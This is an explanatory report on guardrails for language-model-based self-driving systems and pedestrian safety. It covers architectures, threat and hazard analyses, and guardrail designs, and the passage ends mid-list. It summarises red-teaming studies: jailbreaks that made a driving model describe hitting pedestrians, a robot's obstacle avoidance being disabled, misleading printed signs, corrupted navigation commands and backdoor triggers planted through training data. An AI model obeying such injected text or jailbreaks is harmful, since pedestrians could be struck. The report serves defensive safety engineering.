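# Safety Guardrails for Self-Driving Systems Built on Language Models, and the Risk of Hitting Pedestrians

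## How language models are used to drive, and what stands between them and the road

A self-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using data from its sensors. Some of these systems now include a language model, a neural network trained to predict text; versions used for driving also process camera images. Developers add one for situations that ordinary driving software handles badly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi operator, gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The car has to interpret the officer's gestures, and general knowledge of the world helps with that.

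A language model can be wrong, and people can manipulate it with words. A failure that would produce a bad answer in a chat window may cause a car to hit a person on a crosswalk. What stops the car if the model outputs a dangerous command depends mostly on where the model sits in the driving software and on what comes after it.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Conventional driving software works in stages, starting with data from the sensors. In Waymo's cars, lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed, even in rain or fog. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.

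In planning, a decision layer first chooses what the car does next, such as stop, yield or proceed. A path planner then sets the car's path and its speed at each point along it. The controller converts this plan into steering, throttle and brake commands and keeps correcting them as the car moves. Each pass through the control loop takes only about 20 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026).

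Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres short of a crosswalk with no traffic light, when a person steps off the kerb beside a parked van two metres wide and walks at 1.4 metres per second. At constant speed, the car reaches the crosswalk in 2.7 seconds. By then the person has walked 3.8 metres and is 1.8 metres past the van, near the middle of the lane. Conventional software handles this if every stage works. Perception detects the pedestrian, prediction forecasts that they will enter the lane, the decision layer selects "yield", the path planner draws a path that ends before the crosswalk, and the controller brakes.

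If perception misses a person, the later stages get no signal to brake for them. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a research roadmap, warns that even a slightly wrong estimate of the direction an object is facing can lead to a catastrophic decision. It adds that most driving systems with a language model rely heavily on upstream perception software, so they inherit its mistakes.

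### Adviser, chooser or driver

Wu and colleagues show that researchers have used language models at every stage of this chain. For safety, sorting the designs by the model's output is more useful than sorting them by stage, because the output is what a check has to work with. A model can advise a conventional planner, choose from a list of manoeuvres, or output the path itself.

Waymo uses a vision-language model to advise the car's planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. A sensor encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, a system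 that considered only geometry could drive past, but the language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

Waymo keeps the language model out of real-time control because such models are too slow for it and judge space poorly. According to Guo and Su, a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to produce one answer. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 to 22 metres in that time.

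At the crosswalk, the adviser might mistake a pedestrian adjusting a bag for one waving the car through. The planner still has its own measurement of a person walking into the lane, so the mistake does harm only to the extent that advice can outweigh that measurement. An assessor should find out whether advice can only make the car more cautious or also less. Even advice that only adds caution carries a risk because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a falsely detected pedestrian can cause an abrupt stop and possibly a collision. Advice can also be out of date if the model runs out of step with the control loop, so a report that the crosswalk is empty may arrive after someone has stepped onto it.

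Some designs save time by consulting the language model only when a scene looks difficult. Guo and Su describe DualDriveVLA, a research system that calls its language model in about 15% of scenarios and runs 1.9 times faster than a version that always calls it. It scored 91.00 on the NAVSIM planning benchmark, against 92.10 for a variant that ran both components on every frame and kept the better output. The loss is small on average, but safety now also depends on the component that decides when to call the language model. If that component classes a crosswalk as routine, the system won't consult the language model there, even if someone is crossing.

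**The language model can choose the manoeuvre**, such as "yield", "stop" or "change lanes", while conventional software works out how to carry it out. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the chipmaker's Alpamayo family of driving models, calls these choices meta-actions and lists passing them to a conventional planner as one of the uses. At the crosswalk, the dangerous output is the word "proceed". The car may still brake if the path planner treats that word as a preference, which it can override when it detects the pedestrian. A planner that treats it as a command will instead search for the best way to proceed.

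A short list of manoeuvres is easy to check. A rule can forbid "proceed" whenever a person is on the crosswalk, without anyone having to interpret free text. But the model's choices are far from reliable. On NVIDIA's internal test sets, the largest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored about 75 out of 100 for overlap with the reference manoeuvres in sideways movement and about 62 in speeding up and slowing down, the choices that matter most to pedestrians. A mismatch need not be dangerous, since a car can often yield a little earlier or later without harm, but the score is low enough that the choices still need a later check.

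A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs a driving path or control command, sometimes with written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) divides these models into three parts: an encoder for the images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the action. Alpamayo has this structure. Its language model takes camera video, the car's recent motion and an optional text prompt, and writes a causal explanation of what it is about to do. A second network then generates the path as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. The model represents the path internally as a series of accelerations and curvatures, which guarantees that a real car could follow it.

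A path can be unsafe even if the car is physically able to follow it, such as one that goes straight over the crosswalk at 40 km/h. In the example, the 27th point of that path would be on the crosswalk at the moment the pedestrian is in the middle of the lane. A rule can't catch this by looking for the word "proceed", because the path consists only of points. A check has to compare those points with the predicted positions of people.

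The written explanation is a poor substitute for that comparison because it may not match the planned path. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37% in the first Alpamayo model, so the two did not always agree before that training. The text could say the car will slow for a pedestrian while the path continues at full speed, and a check of the text alone would miss the mismatch.

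### Refusals inside the model, checks outside it

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something this training should make it refuse. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads, such as a sign in view, that the model treats as an instruction. A jailbreak usually comes through a channel meant for instructions, for instance as a passenger's spoken request, while an injection can come from anything the camera sees. Li and colleagues conclude that a driving or robot model built on a language model inherits all of that model's weaknesses, including its vulnerability to prompt injection and jailbreaks.

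Language models can also produce dangerous outputs without an attacker. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", meaning that they output things that aren't true.

Trained refusals are weak protection in a car for two reasons. First, the same network produces both the refusals and the driving decisions, so a manipulated input that corrupts a decision may also disable the refusal. Second, a chatbot that declines to answer leaves things as they were, but a car whose planner returns nothing at 40 km/h keeps rolling towards the crosswalk until another component brakes.

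A guardrail is any check outside the model that can block or change the model's output. It can screen instructions early in the chain, or examine a manoeuvre or path in the middle. A safety filter is a guardrail that applies fixed rules to the final throttle, brake and steering command, whatever reasoning led to it. When a guardrail blocks an output, it must also substitute a better action. The usual last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely.

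A check outside the model still has to be accurate and fast. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe attempts in which it never intervenes, and its false positive rate is the share of safe instructions or actions that it wrongly blocks. A guardrail that stopped the car at every crosswalk would have a very low bypass rate but be useless on a city street. Li and colleagues note that a correct intervention may achieve nothing if it takes too long to compute, and a car's movement, unlike a chat reply, cannot be filtered afterward.

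### What is on public roads in late 2026

The chat assistant in the cabin, which answers questions, sets the temperature or looks up a restaurant, is often mistaken for a language model that drives. Wu and colleagues treat this kind of interface separately from driving, and a mistake by such an assistant cannot by itself move the car as long as the assistant is not connected to the planner. However, the newer Alpamayo models accept navigation commands in ordinary language and adjust the car's path to follow them, and NVIDIA lists following passengers' instructions among the family's uses. If an assistant can pass a passenger's words to the planner, the safety analysis should include the assistant.

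The other is a car whose software learned from a language model but doesn't include one. Developers do this through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Guo and Su cite Orion-Lite, a research model that takes in only images and has 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It outperformed the seven-billion-parameter language-based model it was trained to imitate on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark. A car running such a model has no text input to manipulate, though it may have inherited the larger model's faults. So when a maker says it developed a system "with" a vision-language-action model, the car itself may or may not run that model.

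It also matters whether a human is watching the road. Nordqvist (2026) summarises the US road safety regulator's automation levels in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving*. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a permitted area and set of conditions.

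Waymo is the clearest case of a language model helping to drive cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. By August 2026, its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The company describes the vision-language model as a source of "hints" for the driving software. The original models are too large to run in the car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with the same overall structure.

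NVIDIA's position is harder to determine because its documents conflict. An undated product page for DRIVE AV, the driving software that NVIDIA sells to carmakers, describes Alpamayo as already deployed in it. The August 2026 fact sheet describes the published Alpamayo models as tools for use in data centres, from which carmakers can distil models small enough for a vehicle. In the fact sheet, NVIDIA estimates that the first production cars with distilled versions will arrive around late 2026 or early 2027, and warns against treating download counts as evidence of deployment. The fact sheet is dated and specific, so it is the better guide to what customers had in August. The first Alpamayo model had driven on city streets by then, but only in road tests.

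The company has since released a version meant to run in the car, though its release does not mean that any cars use it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has two billion parameters and writes out its reasoning only when a scene calls for it. On NVIDIA's in-car computer, it turns a camera image into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds. This is several times faster than the delays Guo and Su quote but still slower than the control loop, so a faster controller has to follow each path while the model works on the next. Training in a closed-loop simulator, where the system's actions change what it sees next, raised its driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without such training. This is a relative gain and does not show how often the system would hit pedestrians.

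The best-documented customer for DRIVE AV is Mercedes-Benz, whose city driving system is MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* (2026) reports that a limited version is already on sale in the United States, for $1,950 on the CLA, and that it is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise at all times. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, a company page last updated in November 2026, gives a release date of the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany, presumably for the full system. The page describes ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors but mentions no language model. Because NVIDIA's documents conflict, it would be rash to assume that a language model controls the CLA.

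There is less evidence about the British developer Wayve. Mercedes-Benz names it as a new partner, whose "AI Driver" will provide assisted driving in the city and on the motorway in an upcoming car. Wayve also created LingoQA, a test in which models answer questions about driving scenes, so it does work with language. Neither fact shows that a language model chooses the path in a car on sale. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng are on NVIDIA's list of partners for its in-car computers and sensor designs, but according to the fact sheet, companies on this list do not necessarily use Alpamayo. Their use of NVIDIA's computers also doesn't show which model drives their cars or what checks it.

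### What the makers disclose about the check

Waymo gives the fullest account of its safeguards. A separate onboard validation layer checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as what Waymo calls "a hard backstop". At the crosswalk, this layer should reject the path through the pedestrian, whether the error began with the language model or elsewhere in the software.

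Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a set of fixed rules and is not a safety filter in the strict sense. Its learned parts need separate testing. According to the 2025 post, the decoder that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating paths, and the model's list of objects helps make onboard validation possible. If the layer relies on that same list, neither the planner nor the validation layer would account for a pedestrian missing from it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections at once. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not explain in either post whether it has its own perception. The company also reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that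 figure covers the whole system and cannot show how often the validation layer intervened or should have.

NVIDIA's design looks more separate, at least as the company describes it. In its announcement of the software for the CLA, NVIDIA describes a "dual-stack" design: an end-to-end AI system does the core driving, while a conventional safety system, built on a platform called Halos, runs in parallel and adds guardrails. According to the DRIVE AV product page, the conventional side has its own certified perception and planning. If that perception is truly distinct, it could detect a pedestrian the AI system misses.

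It is less clear what happens when the two sides disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. The name suggests a component that chooses which side's output to use, but neither the announcement nor the product page gives its rule for choosing. That rule determines whether the car brakes at the crosswalk when the two sides disagree. Nordqvist notes that the October 2026 announcement of the wider Mercedes-Benz partnership included no independent safety results.

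A carmaker that builds its own system around an Alpamayo model gets even less. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), calls for further testing of the individual parts and the complete system before deployment, using data from the intended use. The carmaker then has to supply the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must also design the guardrails included in that argument and prove that they work.

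## Tracing how a manipulated instruction could end in a collision

Before a carmaker can design guardrails, its security engineers have to work out what each one must stop. They trace how an attacker's action could lead to harm and look for points where something could interrupt it. ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls this threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts list the damage they want to prevent, the threats that could cause it and the path an attacker would have to follow. They then rate how easy the path is and how bad the outcome would be.

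*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes supporting this work with two established tools. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, including impersonation and tampering, and CAPEC is a public catalogue of known attack patterns. The paper combines them in a database and tries the method on examples from the standard. The checklist keeps an analyst from forgetting a category, but the catalogue contains only attacks that someone has already described. For a car that acts on words, it is better to start by asking where the words come from, who can change them, and what the car may do as a result.

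### Who can put words in front of the model

An analyst can build the list from everything the model receives in one pass. For each piece of text or image, the analyst identifies which component supplied it and who could have altered it earlier. The analyst then determines the piece's authority, which is the strongest command the car could carry out if the model treated it as genuine.

The table does this for a Level 4 taxi in which a language model chooses the manoeuvre. The right-hand column gives cautious limits that an assessor can compare with a real car's.

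| Channel | Who can write to it | What the model may command as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger speech | Anyone in the cabin, including a child, and any phone or radio playing aloud | A new destination or a stop; the planner decides when and where |
| Navigation text | The map supplier, the routing service, and anyone who can edit a place name or send a destination to the car | A choice between legal turns |
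| Signs and other text in view | Anyone who can put up a sign, print a shirt or paint a van | Slowing down, stopping or taking another route |
| Remote operators | Authorised staff, and anyone who takes over an operator's account or connection | A choice between manoeuvres that the planner has already found safe |
| Software updates | The developer, its suppliers, and anyone who obtains the key that signs updates | Nothing directly, but an update can change every limit in this table |
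| Training data | Data collectors and labellers, and anyone whose material they gather | Nothing directly, but the data shapes every command |

Some of the model's inputs are easy to overlook. Developers usually place standing instructions before each request, and an assistant may keep part of its conversation with the previous passenger. Other components may also pass the model text, such as a list of detected objects.

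Waymo gives passenger speech very little authority. Waymo (2026) describes its cabin assistant, built on Google's Gemini, as independent of the driving software. A passenger can use it to request a pullover, but it does not otherwise control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) says the assistant operates "entirely independently" of the driving software. That is too strong for a safety analysis, because a pullover request does pass from the cabin to the driving side. Still, an analyst can examine a single type of request completely, including whether the driving software alone picks the stopping place.

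Software updates can give an assistant new abilities after the car is sold. An undated Tesla support page says that Grok, the chat assistant in its cars, does not issue commands to the vehicle. According to TechRadar's *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant*, a later update let Grok adjust the climate and open the glovebox. Teslarati (2026) reports that in June Elon Musk promised an owner who wanted to say things like "drop us off right here" that spoken driving instructions would arrive in about three months. It is unclear whether Tesla met that date. Opening a glovebox cannot hurt a pedestrian, but a passenger who says "right here" may be asking the car to stop in a crosswalk. The developer should therefore redo the table before any update that gives an assistant a new ability.

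An attacker could also target navigation text, which seems safer because it usually comes from the maker's own software. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts navigation commands alongside its main instruction, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that corrupting those commands alone could worsen the planned path.

The camera is the hardest input channel to secure, since anyone can put printed text in front of it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found in *CHAI* that such text can mislead vision-language models into choosing an unsafe action. They also explain why the obvious defenses fall short. Authentication works when the people trusted to give instructions form a closed group, such as a household with a smart speaker, but a public street has no such group. Making the model ignore all text would stop it from understanding a road worker's temporary sign.

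Under the rule in the table, signs can make the car more cautious but never less. A fake sign could still delay the car or make it stop somewhere awkward, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. The rule also applies to real signs, so if a road worker's sign directs traffic past a red light, the car has to wait for a remote operator or find another route. That is reasonable at a crosswalk, but a fleet that did it at every roadworks would block a lot of traffic.

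These limits cannot depend on the model to keep the channels apart. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that attackers can plant hidden triggers in driving models through training data. It also points out that modular software keeps risks separate, while a vision-language model processes sensor data and control logic together. A later check receives the word "proceed", usually with no way to determine whether it came from a remote operator or a poster. In effect, any source can trigger the commands that the model is allowed to issue for its most trusted source.

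Sending a remote operator's permission straight to the planner over its own authenticated connection is safer than sending it to the model as text. Suppose an operator needs to send the car across a solid line to get around a blocked lane. If the permission reaches the model as text, the model must be able to make the car cross solid lines, and a sign might trigger the same action.

### The links between an instruction and a collision

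Misleading text can cause a collision only if someone first gets it into a channel that reaches the model. The choice of channel affects how many cars are exposed. A passenger can affect one car on one trip, a sign every car that passes it, and a corrupted update or training set a whole fleet.

The model then has to produce a plan that is dangerous at that place and time. Most misleading text will fail at this step, because the model ignores it or because the resulting manoeuvre is safe, such as a left turn at an empty junction.

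For a manipulated instruction to cause a collision, the car must also be able to carry out the resulting plan. If the model only advises a conventional planner, a dangerous sentence must still be dangerous after it is converted into the signals the planner accepts. If the model picks from a list of actions, it can do no worse than the worst action on the list, so a short list offers some protection. A vision-language-action model lacks these protections because it outputs a path directly.

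For a collision to happen, every later guardrail must also fail. Guardrails count as separate links only if they can fail separately, so two with a common-cause failure, such as a pedestrian missing from a list that both use, count as one. A guardrail that the model can disable adds no link. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) switched off a robot dog's obstacle avoidance through its language interface.

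The last condition is a person in the car's path. For random errors, it may be fair to lower the estimated risk because the road is often empty. For attacks, the analyst should assume that a person is there, because someone who puts up a sign can choose a busy crosswalk. For the same reason, it would also be wrong to multiply the probabilities of the links as though they were independent.

A collision can also happen without manipulation, if a passenger innocently says something ambiguous or the model misreads a genuine sign. The later safeguards have to work in those cases too.

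### A worked hazard analysis for a crosswalk

A car is travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres from the crosswalk described in the previous section, when a person steps off the kerb beside a parked van. The hazardous event is that the car continues across the crosswalk at that speed while the person is in its lane.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates such an event by severity, exposure and controllability. The impact could kill the pedestrian, so severity is S3, the highest rating. Exposure is also rated highest, at E4, because a city taxi meets people on crosswalks on almost every trip. Controllability depends on whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. The taxi has no driver and the pedestrian has little time to jump back, so controllability is C3, the worst rating. The three ratings give ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels.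 *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analyses written with the help of language models, deals with the same kind of assessment.

A supervising driver would be little help here. If the van hides the person until they pass its outer edge, 1.4 seconds after leaving the kerb, the car will have covered 15.9 of its 30 metres by the time they are visible. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.8 metres to stop. That leaves 5.3 metres, or 0.48 seconds, to detect the person and get the brakes working. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, only 0.16 seconds remain. Few drivers could react in either time, so a Level 2 version of this car should keep the C3 rating.

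It would be very hard to demonstrate that a language model of this size meets ASIL D, but ISO 26262 allows the developer to place the requirement on a separate component instead. That component must be sufficiently independent and able to prevent the collision whatever the model does. This provision is the formal reason for putting a safety filter behind the model.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, however, and a model that follows a misleading sign may be working as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations when nothing has broken, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. If three teams apply these standards separately, each may assume that another is dealing with the sign. This is less likely if all three analyse the same hazardous event.

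The ratings establish how serious the event is but not how the model could cause it. For that, analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes as one of the most influential methods in safety engineering. The analyst takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Each hazard found this way then leads to a safety constraint. At the crosswalk, the four are:

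- **A wrong command.** The model outputs "proceed" while someone is crossing or about to cross.
- **A missing command.** The model should output "yield" but outputs nothing, perhaps because it is still processing a passenger's question.
- **A command at the wrong time.** "Yield" arrives too late for the car to stop, or the car acts on a "proceed" that was correct before someone stepped out.
- **A command that ends too soon.** The car yields to one pedestrian and sets off again while a second is still crossing.

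A test set of malicious instructions would mainly detect the wrong "proceed" and could miss the other failures. The requirements in the next table cover all four, with one row for each step toward a collision.

| Link | Requirement at the crosswalk |
|---|---|
| Access | Passenger speech and text in view shall never raise the car's speed, grant it right of way or change a safety setting. |
| Dangerous plan | The rest of the system shall treat every plan as possibly unsafe, whatever explanation comes with it, and shall slow the car if no new plan arrives on time. |
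| A plan the car can carry out | The planner shall accept only manoeuvres from a fixed list. It shall not start or continue "proceed" while anyone is on the crosswalk or about to enter it. |
| Failure of the plan check | The plan check shall reject any path that meets a person's predicted position and substitute a braking path. |
| Failure of the safety filter | The filter shall start full braking within 0.4 seconds of a person coming into view, without using the language model. No channel shall be able to switch it off. |
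| Person in the path | If a parked vehicle hides part of the crosswalk, the car shall approach slowly enough to stop for someone who steps out. |

A tester can mark each of these as a pass or a fail. A requirement that "the model shall not follow malicious instructions" would be much weaker, because nobody can list every malicious instruction.

The 0.4-second requirement comes from the dry-road calculation, with a small allowance. On a wet road, a filter that met it would still act too late at 40 km/h, so the car must slow down before a pedestrian comes into view. An analysis of the language model alone would have missed this, since the collision could happen even if every command were correct.

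Manipulation can also enter outside the car, when developers use a language model to draft the hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a drafting tool. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved validation errors. Either could remove a requirement from the table before anyone builds the guardrail. An engineer should check the requirements against the car's actual design, and the developer should record which model and system description produced the draft.

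### How much of the route experiments have covered

In all five trials, Robey and colleagues got Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model, to describe driving into pedestrians, after it had refused every direct request to do so. This shows that a model trained to refuse could still produce a dangerous plan.

In the experiment, Dolphins took a short recorded video and a text prompt and produced a text answer. No planner turned that answer into a path, no safety filter was used, and no car moved. The researchers also had full access to the model and could type directly into its text input, which a passenger or a person with a sign could not do. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, reports that the researchers could manipulate self-driving systems "into colliding with pedestrians", but their paper supports only a narrower claim about written plans.

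Dolphins is also an old research model, adapted from the general model OpenFlamingo, so its exact results are a poor guide to the models that companies are preparing for cars in late 2026. The weakness may well remain, given what *ReasonBreak* found with the much newer Alpamayo 1.5, but measuring how often it appears and how easily someone could exploit it would require new tests on each model.

The Santa Cruz study covers access better, because the researchers printed real signs and photographed them from a robot's viewpoint in different lighting. But none of its driving tests put a car on a road. One set used photographs from a public driving dataset, and the other used a small robot car inside a university building, with a second robot as the obstacle and no people present. Burbano and colleagues tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL, and describe no separate safety filter.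 UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, reports an 81.8% success rate "on driverless cars", but that figure comes from models choosing actions for photographs.

The runs without any attack are at least as informative for designing guardrails as the runs with one. With the misleading signs removed, InternVL still chose to move towards the obstacle in about 17% of the robot tests, and GPT-4o did so in about 4%. A defence that looked only for suspicious text would have missed these errors, but a check that compared the command with the obstacle's position could have caught them as well as the errors caused by the signs.

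Together, the two studies give good evidence that misleading text can reach a model through a camera and that a manipulated model can produce a dangerous plan. Neither study measures what happens when a real planner and a working safety filter receive that plan. Quoting the attack success rates as collision rates assumes that every later protection always fails.

### Why trained refusals work poorly for driving

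Refusal training can work reasonably well when the harm is visible in the request. Instructions for building a bomb, for example, are dangerous no matter who reads them or where.

Robey and colleagues argue that a command to move forward is harmless if the way is clear but may be lethal if someone is standing there. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a model cannot learn from the words alone when to refuse. They conclude that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That is a broad conclusion to draw from three robots, but the reasoning applies to any vehicle that takes spoken or written instructions.

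Dolphins refused all five direct requests to drive into pedestrians, but in all five trials it agreed to a direct request to accelerate through a stop sign, where people on foot rely on drivers stopping. One possible explanation is that a request to hit people resembles the harmful requests in ordinary refusal training, while a request about a stop sign sounds like an ordinary driving instruction. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, and the model's training may have had other gaps.

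More examples of harmful driving requests would help somewhat, but they would not solve a problem of timing. Suppose a passenger says "keep going, we're late" just as the pedestrian steps off the kerb behind the van. No one is visible to the passenger or the cameras, so it is reasonable to accept the request. When the pedestrian comes into view 1.4 seconds later, the same instruction is dangerous. A model that checked the request only when it arrived would have been right to accept it and could still hit the person. The car has to keep checking its plan against the scene for as long as it acts on the instruction.

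Stricter refusals would also interfere with normal use. Passengers most often need to say "go", "turn here" and "pull over", and each of these could be dangerous in some situations. A model trained to refuse any instruction that could be dangerous would refuse nearly everything.

Burbano and colleagues reach a similar position by studying attacks. They argue that a robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, its surroundings and its task. This leaves open which part of the system should decide. In one of their robot tests, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, but its final decision was still to proceed. A more dependable design gives the decision to a component that measures where people are and does not read the instruction, so the wording cannot affect whether it treats the crosswalk as empty.

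### What has happened on real roads

Two news searches found no confirmed road collision caused by a jailbreak, but they did not cover regulators' crash data or incident databases, so they cannot rule one out. Such a collision could also be hard to recognise. Unless the car stores the text its model received and the command that followed, investigators may see only that it failed to brake. To address this, a developer can add a logging requirement to the hazard analysis, with a time stamp and source channel for every instruction.

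The closest case found in the searches involved an ordinary voice command. On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car in China hit a highway barrier after its voice system misinterpreted a command to turn off the reading lights and switched off the headlights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Global Times adds that attempts to turn the headlights back on failed before the crash. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that a Lynk & Co sales executive confirmed the incident.

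The crash shows how a misunderstood instruction can lead to a collision. The voice system controlled the headlights, which the driver needed to see the road, and no guardrail kept them on while the car was moving in the dark. The car hit a barrier, but a person walking along an unlit road would have been in just as much danger. The crash is not evidence about jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to trick the car and a human was driving it.

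Owners of other electric cars then tried similar commands. Ismail reports that their cars mostly blocked specific requests to turn off the headlights, but that a vaguer request to turn off all the lights worked on some models. Turning off all the lights is sensible in a garage, so a list of forbidden phrases will always have trouble with that request. Lynk & Co responded with an over-the-air update that stops the voice system from turning off the headlights while the car is moving, however the driver words the request. The driver can still turn them off by hand.

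## Checking instructions and plans before the car acts

Lynk & Co could fix its cars by blocking a single action. But when a language model drives, the same action may be safe or dangerous depending on the scene, so developers need guardrails that judge an instruction or plan before the car acts on it. Some of the best evidence on these guardrails comes from simulated kitchens, because researchers have tested most of them on household robots and only a few on driving.

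### Where to check, and what to do with a bad plan

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts guardrails by when they intervene. An input check reads the instruction, sometimes with a camera image, before the model starts planning. A plan check examines the finished plan before the robot moves. An action check runs just before every step of the task.

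When the hurried passenger says "keep going", an input check can examine only the words, which are harmless. A plan check can compare the resulting manoeuvre or path with the people detected so far. An action check provides another chance to catch the danger when the pedestrian steps out from behind the van.

Later checks can use more information but have less time. In the household tests, a classifier that rejected attacks from their wording alone took 2% to 6% of the time an unguarded robot spent on the same task. Rejecting attacks after the plan was generated took 30% to 88% of that time.

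Guardrails also use different methods to check a request. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they cover only the hazards that their writers listed. A trained classifier, a model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe, can recognise wording that nobody anticipated, but it also makes unexpected mistakes. Some designs have several language models debate the request, which is the slowest method.

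A guardrail that finds a problem can block the request or trigger a new plan. If it blocks a passenger's request, the car continues on its existing course, but if it blocks the current path, it has to supply another immediately, usually one in which the car brakes.

Asking the model for a new plan may keep the trip going, but it takes time and the new plan may be no better. Even with the fast Alpamayo 2 Edge, a car moving at 50 km/h travels more than two metres during each attempt. A developer could allow one retry, and only while the car still has room to stop.

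A guardrail can also pass the decision to a person. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots that do this too readily can overwhelm their operators and add delay. A remote operator can clarify an ambiguous destination while the car keeps driving, but cannot help when the car has half a second to react to a pedestrian.

Researchers have proposed guardrails of this kind for cars since at least 2024. In *A Superalignment Framework in Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Kong, Braunl and colleagues (2024) placed a group of language models between the vehicle and a model in the cloud to filter out irrelevant queries and check the answers against driving rules. They evaluated the prompts of eleven driving systems and ran 250 question-and-answer tests about road scenes. The tests involved no driving, even in simulation, so they don't show whether the guardrail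 prevents collisions.

### Narrowing what reaches the model

An instruction is easiest to check if it can take only a few forms. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces everything a passenger says to three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. A language model rephrases the request as one of these for the passenger to confirm. The driving software then receives only the number 0, 1 or 2.

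With this design, a manipulated sentence can at worst produce the wrong number. "Drive faster" is still dangerous at a crosswalk, so the planner must be able to override it. The confirmation step catches misunderstandings, but it is too slow for a passenger who shouts "stop" after seeing someone in the road. A developer could have the car obey "stop" immediately and ask for confirmation only when a command would make the car less cautious.

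Three commands are too few for a taxi, because passengers also want to specify a lane, a turn or a place to get out. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that they may speak in fragments such as "over there", and that speech recognition may get their words wrong without their knowing. It suggests treating an instruction as a soft constraint, meaning a preference that the system follows only if the traffic rules allow it and rechecks as the scene changes.

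Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, built an input check specifically for driving. Their system, Jev-AD, uses a model called Jev that answers fixed questions with probabilities and does not write text. When the passenger speaks, Jev answers four questions:

- Does the command explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law?
- Is it unrelated to driving?
- How aggressively does it ask the car to drive, on a scale from "stop" to "as fast as possible"?
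- Which manoeuvre does it request, if any?

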